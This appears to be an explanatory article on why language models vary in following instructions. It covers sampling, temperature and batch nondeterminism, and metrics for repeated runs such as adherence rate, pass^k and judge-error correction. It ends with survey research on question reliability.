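# Instruction design and the stability of AI model behavior

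## Why one instruction can produce different behavior

Instruction design is the practice of writing text, from one sentence to a long policy, to guide how a language model behaves. Much of this text sits in a system prompt, which a developer or operator places before the user's conversation. People who write system prompts often learn early that a model can follow a rule in one run and break it in the next on the same input.

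Suppose an online shop gives its support assistant this rule: "Resolve refund disputes yourself where possible, and escalate serious cases to a human." A customer complains that a refund never arrived. In most runs the assistant looks up the order. In others it immediately hands the case to a human or first asks the customer a question, and occasionally it refuses the request. The rule has a common problem, which is that a reasonable person could defend at least three of these four responses.

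### From text to a chosen word

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example of a refund assistant much like this one, with numbers small enough to follow by hand. The model first splits its input (the system prompt, the conversation and anything the system has retrieved) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn those tokens into a list of numbers that represents all the text so far. The model then uses that list to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

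The worked example has only four candidates, each standing for an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating scores 1.35, asking for clarification scores 1.0 and denying the request scores −1.0. Because one score is negative and they don't sum to one, a function called softmax is needed to convert them to probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The lookup's probability is 12.182 divided by 19.125, or 0.637. Escalating gets 0.202, asking for clarification gets 0.142 and denying the request gets 0.019.

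Then the decoder, the part of the system that selects a token, draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each candidate token covers a part of that interval equal in length to its probability, and the decoder selects the token whose part contains the number. Over a hundred runs, the assistant would look up the order about 64 times, escalate about 20 times, ask a question about 14 times and refuse about twice. The runs differ only in the numbers drawn, because the model's calculation is the same each time.

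Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draw matters. It divides every score before the softmax step, so that the probability of candidate *i* with score *z* at temperature *T* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With the same four scores, Hydari and Iqbal get these probabilities:

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
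| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. This prevents rare outcomes better than it reduces variation among likely ones. If the refund assistant kept only its top two candidates at temperature 1, denials would disappear, but escalations would rise from 20% to 24% of runs.

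A developer can also fix the seed, the starting value of the pseudo-random generator. With the same model, software, hardware and input, the same seed then gives the same draws and the same answer, which is useful for replaying a failure. Fixing the seed doesn't change the probabilities the model assigns to different actions, so another seed may still produce a different action.

The decoder appends each chosen token to the text, and the model computes its next scores from the longer text, so an early difference changes the odds for everything after it. In a chat, this may only change the wording of an apology. In an agent, where software turns the model's output into actions such as database queries, a few tokens can matter a great deal. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that queries for "active" customers in one run and for "active" or "pending" customers in another. The two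 queries return different data, which becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next action.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so in practice the software takes the highest-scoring token each time instead of drawing one at random. This method is called greedy decoding. With it, the refund assistant should look up the order in every run, but on a real server it may still sometimes skip the lookup.

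A model can respond differently to the same instruction because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the variation comes mainly from changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and its low-level routines (kernels) split their sums differently depending on how many requests there are. That number depends on the server's load, which no single user controls. The lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors in a graphics chip, which might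 finish their partial sums in a different order each time. The paper showed that this explanation is mostly wrong, since multiplying the same two matrices on such a chip a thousand times gives the same result to the last bit. Willison (2025), a programmer who had believed the older explanation, found the paper's argument convincing.

Later measurements show how such tiny errors become visible. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five models and found that batching changed the selected token at only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. But an answer has hundreds of steps, and one changed token is enough to make the answer different. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again under realistic load, and compared the outputs token by token. Usually hundreds of tokens matched, and some answers matched for all 512, but most pairs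 diverged almost immediately after the first mismatch.

Rounding changes a model's top token only when the leading scores are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 steps of a very small model run alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times, always among the 1,405 steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart.

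Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so can slow the system. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven needed such a mode, the whole batch slowed from 931 tokens a second to 415. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to widen the gap between its top two scores. The share of answers that changed with batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

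Besides batching, the number and type of chips and the numerical precision can also change outputs under greedy decoding, according to earlier experiments reviewed in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). In *Randomness in large language models*, Vilhuber (2026) also lists silent model updates and expert routing, in which a model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, as causes of variation. Vilhuber advises researchers to treat a model's output as a draw from a distribution, whatever the temperature setting.

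Some operators can no longer set the temperature. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI...*, ran seven models at temperature zero but had to make an exception for Claude Opus 4.8, which does not accept a temperature through Amazon's Bedrock service. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, found that OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature for GPT-5.4 when the user sets a reasoning effort level. For models like these, the wording of the instruction is one of the few controls operators still have.

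### When the surroundings vary

WatchPoint is a system that inspects a web application after a coding agent's work fails its tests, then gives the agent its findings. To see how much of the apparent benefit was noise, Yang and colleagues compared runs with and without this feedback. They reasoned that first attempts should have the same results in both, because feedback arrives only after a first attempt fails. But at temperature zero, first-attempt results flipped between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) with one coding model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another.

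Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the agent's environment rather than to sampling. In their logs, a development server sometimes started too late for the agent's first query, a command timed out in only one run, or a directory listing came back in a different order. They did not test for batch effects, so rounding may also explain some of the differences.

The 11.5% is hard to interpret because an agent that fails a task twice skips the rest of that project, and the skipped tasks count against it. One early failure can therefore change many results. The two runs are also less alike than Yang and colleagues assume, because feedback that helps the agent pass an early task also lets it attempt later tasks it would otherwise have skipped. The projects where they switched the feedback off provide cleaner evidence. On one of these, the agent passed half the tasks in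 one run and none in the other, counting retries. No rewording of the task would have made the server start on time, so an instruction writer who blames every failure on the prompt will sometimes fix the wrong thing.

### Four comparisons

People call a model inconsistent on the strength of quite different comparisons:

- The same model gets exactly the same input again. Differences here are run-to-run variation.
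- The same model gets a reworded or reformatted input with the same intended meaning. Differences here are prompt sensitivity, but one run per wording can't establish it, since two runs of a single wording might have differed just as much.
- A new version of the model gets the same input. Because providers sometimes update a model without notice, a tester who repeats a test a month later may be making this comparison without knowing it.
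- A different model gets the same input.

An instruction's effect can be stable in one respect but not in another. For example, a rule might produce the same action in a hundred runs of one model and a different action in all hundred runs of its successor.

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) compares how repeated runs, prompts and models affect accuracy. The study gave three models 993 exam questions on Scrum, a set of rules for organizing software teams, under three prompts, five times each. A model's accuracy varied by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points between repeated runs. Accuracy differed far more between models, with a best result of 97.48% for the strongest and 90.65% for the weakest. Prompts generally made less difference than models, though they did more than reword the question. One asked for brief reasoning,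 and another asked for a justification from the official Scrum Guide.

The small change in total score between runs is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. If ten answers change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right, the total stays the same. To find out whether a model gives the same answers each time, a tester has to compare them question by question.

### Stable is not the same as correct

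One of the exam questions asks whether the Product Owner, a role in Scrum, is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. The answer key has "false", because the Scrum Guide assigns that job to the whole team. All three models answered "true", and pointing them to the guide did not correct the error. Vilar and colleagues suspect that years of blog posts and training courses, which treat the Product Owner as the main contact, influenced the models more than the official text did.

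For instructions, this means that the adherence rate and self-agreement can differ. The adherence rate is the share of runs in which the model does what the instruction requires, and self-agreement is the share of pairs of runs that reach the same outcome. A model that breaks a rule in every run has an adherence rate of zero and perfect self-agreement. Variation in wording can also be harmless, as when the refund assistant writes the customer a different sentence in each of a hundred runs but looks up the order every time.

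### The idea to be tested

The mechanics suggest that when an instruction leaves several behaviors plausible, which one occurs depends on chance. Temperature changes the probabilities that a given set of scores produces, whereas the instruction helps set the scores themselves. Suppose the shop rewrites its rule to require an order lookup before anything else, and the score for that action rises from 2.5 to 4.5 while the others stay the same. At temperature 1, the probability of a lookup then rises from 64% to 93%, a bigger gain than halving the temperature achieved. The wider gap between scores would also make rounding errors less likely to change the outcome at temperature zero.

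Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's near-tie result is consistent with this explanation, but they studied single tokens in a small model and did not vary any instructions. Their result does not show that vague or incomplete rules produce near-ties between whole courses of action.

One question on the Scrum exam asks where a team should record its most impactful improvements, and the Scrum Guide supports two answers, depending on which passage the reader applies. Under the crudest form of the hypothesis, the models should have split between them, but all three picked the same answer, which the key marks wrong. A model can still strongly favor one reading of a text that people can read in two ways. The stability of its behavior therefore depends on how probable each reading is to the model, which a writer can't learn by rereading the instruction.

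## Measuring how much behavior varies

A writer who can't tell from an instruction's text which behavior a model will favor can run the instruction many times and count how often each behavior occurs. But the same runs can look steady or erratic depending on which statistic the tester computes and how they classify each response.

### Counting the outcomes of repeated runs

Suppose a tester sends the refund assistant the same complaint five times and labels each response with an outcome, such as "looked up the order" or "escalated". The adherence rate needs a standard to count against, here that the assistant should look up the order first. If *c* of *n* runs meet it, the rate is

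a = c / n

Self-agreement needs no standard, because it only compares the runs with each other. If outcome *j* occurs n_j times, the share of pairs with the same outcome is

A = Σ_j n_j (n_j − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

Five runs make ten pairs. If three runs look up the order and two escalate, three pairs match on the lookup and one on the escalation, so self-agreement is 4/10, or 0.40.

Entropy measures how evenly the outcomes spread. With p_j as the share of runs that end in outcome *j*, it is

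H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

and its unit is the bit. The highest possible value is log₂ of the number of outcomes, so testers often divide by that maximum to compare rules that allow different numbers of actions.

| Split of five runs | Self-agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

A single run separates each row from the next, so five runs can't support fine comparisons.

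Some studies report a flip rate instead, meaning the share of scenarios in which at least one run differs from the others. It's easy to understand but depends heavily on the number of runs. A scenario with a 90% adherence rate will show a flip in 41% of five-run tests and in 88% of twenty-run tests.

Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that it can be high merely because one outcome is common. If the assistant looks up the order in 90% of all its runs and escalates in the rest, two runs on two unrelated complaints will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance, usually written κ (kappa), subtracts this baseline:

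κ = (A − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Here A is the agreement between runs on the same complaint, and A_e is the agreement expected from the overall frequencies alone. If runs on the same complaint also match 82% of the time, κ is zero, and knowing the complaint doesn't help predict the action. If runs on the same complaint always match, κ is 1. The correction needs several scenarios, since with only one there is nothing to compare it with.

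### Succeeding every time

A 90% adherence rate is less reliable than it sounds when a rule must hold every time. If runs are independent and the assistant follows the rule in each with probability *a*, the probability that it does so in all *k* runs is a^k. With 90% adherence, the chance of eight runs without a failure is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

That calculation assumes that every complaint carries the same 10% risk. Suppose instead that the assistant follows the rule 100% of the time on half the complaints and 80% of the time on the other half. Average adherence is still 90%, but each complaint in the second half has only a 0.8⁸ = 0.17 probability of passing all eight runs, so on average 58% of all complaints pass all eight. In the extreme case, where the assistant always follows the rule on 90% of complaints and always breaks it on the other 10%, 90% of complaints pass all eight.

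The 58% chance of no failures applies when the same complaint is repeated eight times. If eight different customers each bring a complaint drawn at random from the same mix, the chance returns to 43%, because each new customer has a 10% chance of a failure. A tester has to decide which case the deployment resembles.

The usual name for the probability that all *k* attempts succeed is pass^k, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) credits to Yao and colleagues. The paper contrasts it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate pass^k from *n* recorded runs with *c* successes, a tester computes the share of all *k*-run subsets that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts the possible subsets. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) computes this share for each task before averaging over tasks, which preserves the difference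 between safe and risky tasks.

In real tests this difference is large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard, its chance of passing any given task all 20 times would have been about 1 in 50,000, yet it did so on 46.89% of them. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate and second by the share of tasks it passed every time. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time.

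According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the estimated error of such measures falls to zero when all recorded runs succeed, even though the true success probability may be below one. A task with a true success rate of 95% will pass 20 runs out of 20 about 36% of the time.

### Splitting the variation between wordings and runs

Suppose the tester writes the refund rule in four ways that should mean the same thing and runs each version 100 times. The adherence rates are 95%, 90%, 60% and 95%. Each run scores 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the variance of the scores is a(1 − a), where *a* is the adherence rate. The overall rate is 85%, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.

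The law of total variance divides this into two parts. With a_w as the adherence rate of wording *w*,

total variance = variance of the a_w + average of a_w(1 − a_w)

The variation between wordings is the average squared distance of the four rates from 0.85, or (0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0625 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.02125. The variation between runs of the same wording is (0.0475 + 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.0475) / 4 = 0.10625.

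Five-sixths of the variance therefore lies between runs, but wording's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much a rewrite can help. The third wording causes 40 of the 60 failures, and replacing it with one as good as the first would cut the failure rate from 15% to 6.25%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law to test questions instead of wordings. Across many tests and pairs of models, the noise from repeated answers to the same question was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Testers can therefore often compare two models much more precisely by averaging several answers per question.

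Separating variation between wordings from variation between runs of the same wording takes at least two runs per wording. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran each of 10 prompts 100 times on each of 12 models. The task was to think of uses for a plastic bottle, and the researchers scored the originality and number of ideas.

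| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Most of the remainder comes from prompts that suit some models better than others. The prompts mattered a lot for one outcome and very little for the other, so the effect of wording can only be stated for a specific outcome. The 36% figure is also of limited use to an instruction writer for two reasons. Five of the ten prompts added something substantial, such as an example or a creative persona, so the figure covers much more than rewording. The originality score is also an average over all the ideas in a response, which probably smooths out some of the run-to-run variation.

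Averaging reduces the two parts at different rates. If a tester uses *W* wordings with *r* runs each, the variance of the overall average is

V_wordings / W + V_runs / (W × r)

If the wordings are random draws from many possible ones, with the variances from the refund example, 100 runs of a single wording give a standard error of 15 percentage points. Spreading the same 100 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to less than 6. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) bases its more detailed split on this principle and adds a condition from survey methodology that the wordings must all measure the same thing. If one version changes the task or the answer format, the "wording" part will include a real change in meaning.

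A design that needs fewer runs measures variation between runs and variation between wordings in separate experiments. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the spread over 10 seeds for one wording and the spread over 30 wordings at temperature zero. However, the noise for one wording may not be typical of the others. In the refund example, the variance between runs is 0.0475 for the first wording and 0.24 for the third.

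### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for developers who use a model to sort text into categories and want to know how much the phrasing of the prompt matters. They first average the model's output over *Q* wordings of the same task. For an input *x* and a category *y*,

p̄(y | x) = (1/Q) Σ_i p(y | x, wording i)

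Sensitivity is the entropy of that average, divided by its maximum for *C* categories:

S(x) = −Σ_y p̄(y | x) ln p̄(y | x) / ln C

If the refund assistant has four possible actions, and it looks up the order with 15 of 30 wordings and escalates with the other 15, the sensitivity is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. A tester can compute this without knowing which action is right.

Consistency compares two inputs *x* and *x′* that belong to the same category and should get the same treatment:

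consistency = 1 − ½ Σ_y | p̄(y | x) − p̄(y | x′) |

If one complaint leads to a lookup under every wording, and a similar complaint leads to a lookup under 60% of them and escalation under the rest, their consistency is 0.6. Self-agreement differs from consistency because it compares runs on a single input. Errica and colleagues suggest reading their two measures together, though like self-agreement, these cannot replace a check for correctness. If rewording changes the answers in the same way for a whole category, the prompt is probably at fault, but if the changes differ from input to input, the model may be bad at the task.

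One study tested four models on five datasets with 30 wordings per prompt. Adding a description of each category sometimes made a model much less sensitive to wording. It cut the sensitivity of a Mixtral model from 0.203 to 0.013 on one dataset, but raised that of Llama 3 from 0.157 to 0.213 on another.

In their most useful example, Errica and colleagues listed the questions with the highest sensitivity in a task that involved sorting questions by the type of answer they call for. The top ten all asked for dates, such as when the telephone was invented, but the prompt didn't say where dates belong. After they added one sentence saying that dates count as numbers, correct answers on those ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300, though one question, about the year of John F. Kennedy's election, remained almost as sensitive as before. The measure led them to a missing definition, but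 they wrote the sentence after looking at these same questions, so the gain on others may be smaller.

Above temperature zero, sensitivity can't distinguish variation between wordings from variation between runs of the same wording. If each of the 30 wordings gives a lookup in half of its runs and an escalation in the other half, the wording makes no difference, but the average is the same as before, so the sensitivity is still 0.5. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero. At higher temperatures, a tester can compute the entropy for each wording separately and subtract the average of those values from the sensitivity. The result is 0.5 when the results differ between wordings and 0 when they differ only between runs of the same wording.

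### Variation that comes from the scoring

All these measures start from labeled outcomes, and the labels can be wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research. Many of those studies scored multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, without letting it write an answer. Others matched the model's text against a reference word by word. Under one such rule, "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". A new template can therefore lower a model's score by changing only how the model phrases its answers.

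To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, using greedy decoding. They scored the answers with the older methods and with a judge model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the older method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

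The mathematics benchmark supports their explanation. Its rule-based scoring already treated equivalent expressions as equal, and its rankings were equally steady under both methods. So the problem is rigid scoring, and a judge model is only one way to fix it. The judge's labels also agreed closely with those of human annotators, with a κ of 0.92 overall. On questions about stories, κ was 0.67, about the same as the agreement between the humans.

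Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, seem to find the opposite. Changes to test questions that should not affect the answer accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models and over a quarter for commercial ones. Two features of their method explain part of the conflict. They ran each version only once, so their figure includes run-to-run variation and is, as they point out, an upper bound. Their changes also went well beyond paraphrase. Typos and spacing errors lowered the models' scores by 6 to 9 points at worst, whereas paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about a point or less. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was an exception and lost almost 6 points to paraphrases.

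Hua and colleagues report how much the average score changes, whereas Romanou and colleagues also count changes on individual questions, including those that cancel out in the average.

### When the outcome is conduct

The judge in Hua and colleagues' experiment had an answer key. With a rule such as "escalate serious cases," a judge has to decide without one what the assistant did and whether the rule allowed it. Better scoring may therefore remove less of the variation for such rules.

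In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B refused in 83.1% of its responses, but on 32% of the requests, its 20 responses did not all get the same label.

When Larsen switched to a different judge, Llama's flip rate fell from 32% to 27.3%. The average across all four models under the second judge was 24.9%. It dropped to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Merging the categories can therefore remove more than half of the flips, but on about one request in nine the models still sometimes refused and sometimes complied. These figures pool four temperatures, so they overstate the variation a user would see at a fixed temperature. With five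 seeds at temperature 1, the flip rate ranged from 12.6% to 23.6% across models.

Some of these flips come from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests at temperature zero, but the judge labeled the responses to nine of those requests inconsistently. The two judges' raw agreement of 89.1% also overstates how consistent they were with each other. Most responses were refusals, so chance alone would produce about 71% agreement, and κ, which corrects for chance, was 0.62.

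The results don't contradict each other, because Larsen varied seeds and temperatures while Hua and colleagues varied templates. But they suggest that the argument about scoring is weaker when the outcome being measured is conduct. Requests involving copyright were by far the least stable in Larsen's data. Even a careful reader would find it hard to say what counts as complying with such a request, and no scoring method can settle that by matching a response to a reference.

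The effect of judge error on an adherence rate is easy to calculate if the error rates are known. Let q₁ be the share of rule-following responses that the judge passes and q₀ the share of rule-breaking responses that it fails. The measured rate *m* is then

m = q₁a + (1 − q₀)(1 − a)

and solving for the true rate gives

a = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the rate a judge reports, because the uncorrected rate is generally biased. The correction uses a sample that humans have also labeled to estimate q₁, the probability that the judge accepts a response that follows the instruction, and q₀, the probability that it rejects one that doesn't. If q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.80, two wordings with true adherence rates of 95% and 60% will appear to have rates of 91% and 65%, so the measured difference is a quarter smaller than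 the true one.

That holds only if the judge errs equally often on both wordings. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, rigid scoring instead created differences between templates, because its errors depended on the template. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so a tester can't generally apply the rates measured on one agent to another. Similarly, if rewritten instructions make the assistant's replies longer or more hedged, the tester may need to check the judge against human labels again.

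### Steady averages and changing cases

*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six Arabic-centered language models, reports results from three runs of each model on each benchmark, with only the seed changed between runs. Almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point. On ArabicMMLU, a knowledge test with roughly 14,000 questions, the smallest model scored 70.28% with a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

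As with the Scrum exam, a steady total doesn't show that the individual answers stayed the same. On a large test, the total would be steady almost regardless of how much they changed. In the worst case, the model would have a 70% chance of getting any question right, independently on every run. About 63% of the questions would then change between right and wrong at least once in three runs, but the overall score would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, because thousands of independent changes nearly cancel.

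The developers report only averages, so the number of changed answers is unknown, but the spreads allow a rough estimate. Pooled over the six models, the variation on ArabicMMLU is about what one would expect if one answer in ten changed from right to wrong, or wrong to right, between two runs. This estimate treats questions as independent and uses three runs per model, so it could be quite inaccurate.

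Test size also largely explains why scores vary more on some benchmarks than others. The benchmark whose scores vary most, with a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points, has only 100 questions. Its larger swings don't necessarily mean that the models are less reliable on each question.

Hua and colleagues' data show that a model's answers to individual questions can change while its average accuracy stays steady. For each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed between templates, but answers to 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong at least once. The figure was 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 27% across all six benchmarks. Hua and colleagues conclude from these results that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is fair for average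 scores, but less reassuring for someone who depends on the answer to one particular question.

Agents show the same pattern. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on a Claude Sonnet agent that attempted 87 tasks five times each. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so most of the variation came from differences in task difficulty. Still, the agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. When the study repeated tasks from saved benchmark runs, scores tended to fall on tasks with a recorded success and rise on tasks with a recorded failure, as expected when a single recorded run can be lucky or unlucky. Across all tasks, no model's average score changed by more than 0.03.

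For the shop, an adherence rate of 90% could mean that every customer faces a small risk or that one kind of complaint goes wrong every time. A better rule might fix the second problem quickly, but the tester will find that problem only by keeping separate results for each complaint.

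## Which question features make survey answers less repeatable

Survey researchers began studying inconsistent answers decades before language models existed. Someone asked in January whether the government should spend more on schools may well answer differently in March. Sometimes the person has changed their mind, but often they haven't, and the answer might have changed even if the interviewer had called back the next day. Researchers try to measure this chance variation separately from real changes of opinion, because better questions can reduce it.

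### Separating error from real change

The standard theory splits each answer *y* into a true score τ, which is the average answer the person would give over many independent askings, and a random error ε. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from true scores:

reliability = σ²_τ / σ²_y = σ²_τ / (σ²_τ + σ²_ε)

Suppose the answers on a seven-point scale have a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from real differences between people and 1 from random error. Reliability is then 3/4, or 0.75. Reliability depends on who answers as well as on the question. In a group whose true scores have a variance of only 1, the same question with the same amount of error has a reliability of 0.5.

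If nobody changes their mind, the correlation between two interviews equals the reliability. But a correlation of 0.60 could also come from a perfectly reliable question and a lot of real change. A third interview helps because real change accumulates over time, while random error weakens the correlation between any two interviews by the same factor. With ρ as the reliability, and s₁₂ and s₂₃ as the correlations between true scores at successive interviews, the observed correlations are

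r₁₂ = ρ s₁₂,  r₂₃ = ρ s₂₃,  r₁₃ = ρ s₁₂ s₂₃

and therefore

ρ = r₁₂ r₂₃ / r₁₃

If successive interviews correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.48, reliability is (0.60 × 0.60)/0.48 = 0.75. A correlation of 0.60 between the first and third would have meant no real change, and 0.36 would have meant no random error.

This calculation assumes that reliability is the same at every interview, that the errors are unrelated, and that a person's next opinion depends only on their current one. Memory can violate the second assumption, because people who remember their last answer may repeat it, which makes the question look more reliable than it is. Brief but real changes make it look less reliable. For example, someone with a cold may truthfully report worse health, but if the cold is gone by the next interview, the formula counts the difference as error.

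A different design, the multitrait-multimethod experiment, asks people about several topics (traits) in several formats (methods). Oberski and DeCastellarnau (2021), in *Predicting measurement error variance in social surveys*, give the example of asking how satisfied people are with their job on a scale from 0 to 10, and later on a scale from 1 to 5. The interviewer does the same for satisfaction with health and with relationships. With all variables standardized, the model is

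y = r t + e
t = v f + m g

*t* is the true score, *e* is random error, *f* is the person's opinion on the topic and *g* is their habitual reaction to the format. Reliability is r². Validity, in a narrower sense than usual, is v², the share of the true score's variance that comes from opinion on the topic rather than reaction to the format.

The SQP tool described below uses the same definitions, and GESIS's *FAQ* for it gives an example of a format effect. Some people avoid the ends of an 11-point scale, while others use them freely, yet both groups may use a five-point scale in the same way. Such a habit reduces validity but not reliability, since the person repeats it every time.

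The experiment can detect these habits because they inflate correlations between questions in the same format. Suppose that r² is 0.81 and v² is 0.90 for every question, and that the true correlation between job satisfaction and health satisfaction is 0.40. If the two questions use different formats, their answers will correlate at 0.81 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.29. If they use the same format, the shared habit adds 0.81 × 0.10, which raises the correlation to 0.37. Researchers use such differences to estimate *r*, *v* and *m*.

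### Labels, response options and topics

In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick (1991) applied the three-interview method to 96 attitude questions from five American studies. The average reliability was 0.58, so roughly two-fifths of the variance in answers was random error.

Labels made a large difference. Among 13 questions with seven-point scales, the five with a label on every point had an average reliability of 0.78, while the eight with labels only at the ends averaged 0.57. Alwin and Krosnick had predicted this because respondents have to guess what an unlabeled number means, but they expected words to help only if the words were clear. If a survey asks whether people smoke "constantly, frequently, sometimes, rarely or never", each respondent has to decide what "frequently" means. Asking how many cigarettes they smoked in the last 48 hours avoids this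 problem.

On rating scales, reliability generally rose as the number of options increased from three to seven, and nine options did no better than seven. Two-option questions were fairly reliable despite having the fewest options, perhaps because people only have to say which side they are on, not how strongly they feel. Three-option questions were less reliable than those with two or four, although Alwin and Krosnick had expected a middle option to help people with mixed feelings.

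They had also expected an explicit "don't know" option to help, by removing people who would otherwise guess. But on seven-point scales, questions with the option had an adjusted average reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for questions without it. Only three questions lacked the option, so this is weak evidence that it lowers reliability.

Reliability also varied with the subject of the question. It was above 0.7 for party identification and views of candidates, 0.54 for policy issues and 0.48 for people's sense of whether they could influence politics. Question formats tended to differ by topic too. People placed themselves between liberal and conservative on a fully labeled scale, whereas most policy questions had labels only at the ends. The comparison of labels adjusts for the time between interviews but not for topic, so part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.57 may be because people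 know their general political leaning better than their view of a particular policy. Alwin and Krosnick warn that topic and question features were confounded to an unknown degree.

Reliability was also lower when more time passed between interviews, averaging about 0.51 in studies that waited two years and 0.72 in those that waited less than two months. Alwin and Krosnick suspect that some people in the shorter studies remembered their earlier answers, so they trust the lower figure more.

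### Estimating many features at once

Saris and Gallhofer (2007), in *Estimation of the effects of measurement characteristics*, tried to separate the features statistically. They collected 1,023 questions from 87 multitrait-multimethod experiments in English, German and Dutch. They coded each question for its topic, response scale, sentence length, position in the questionnaire and dozens of other features, and then estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Some of the main effects on *r*, the square root of reliability, were:

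| Difference between questions | Effect on *r* |
|---|---|
| 11 response categories instead of 2 | +0.12 |
| Asking for a degree ("how much") | +0.08 |
| All categories labeled instead of none | +0.07 |
| Labels written as full sentences | −0.05 |
| An interviewer asks the questions | −0.05 |
| One more syllable per word, on average | −0.03 |
| Ten more words per sentence, on average | −0.02 |
| National politics instead of life in general | +0.13 |

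If *r* rises by 0.12, from 0.80 to 0.92, reliability rises from 0.64 to 0.85. Switching from two categories to eleven therefore matters a lot, but so does the topic, which a researcher usually can't choose.

Scales were also more reliable if they contained fixed reference points, meaning labels that everyone places at the same spot. "Completely satisfied" has to be the end of the scale, but some people think there is room above "very satisfied". Each fixed point raised *r* by about 0.015 and *v*, the square root of validity, by about 0.02.

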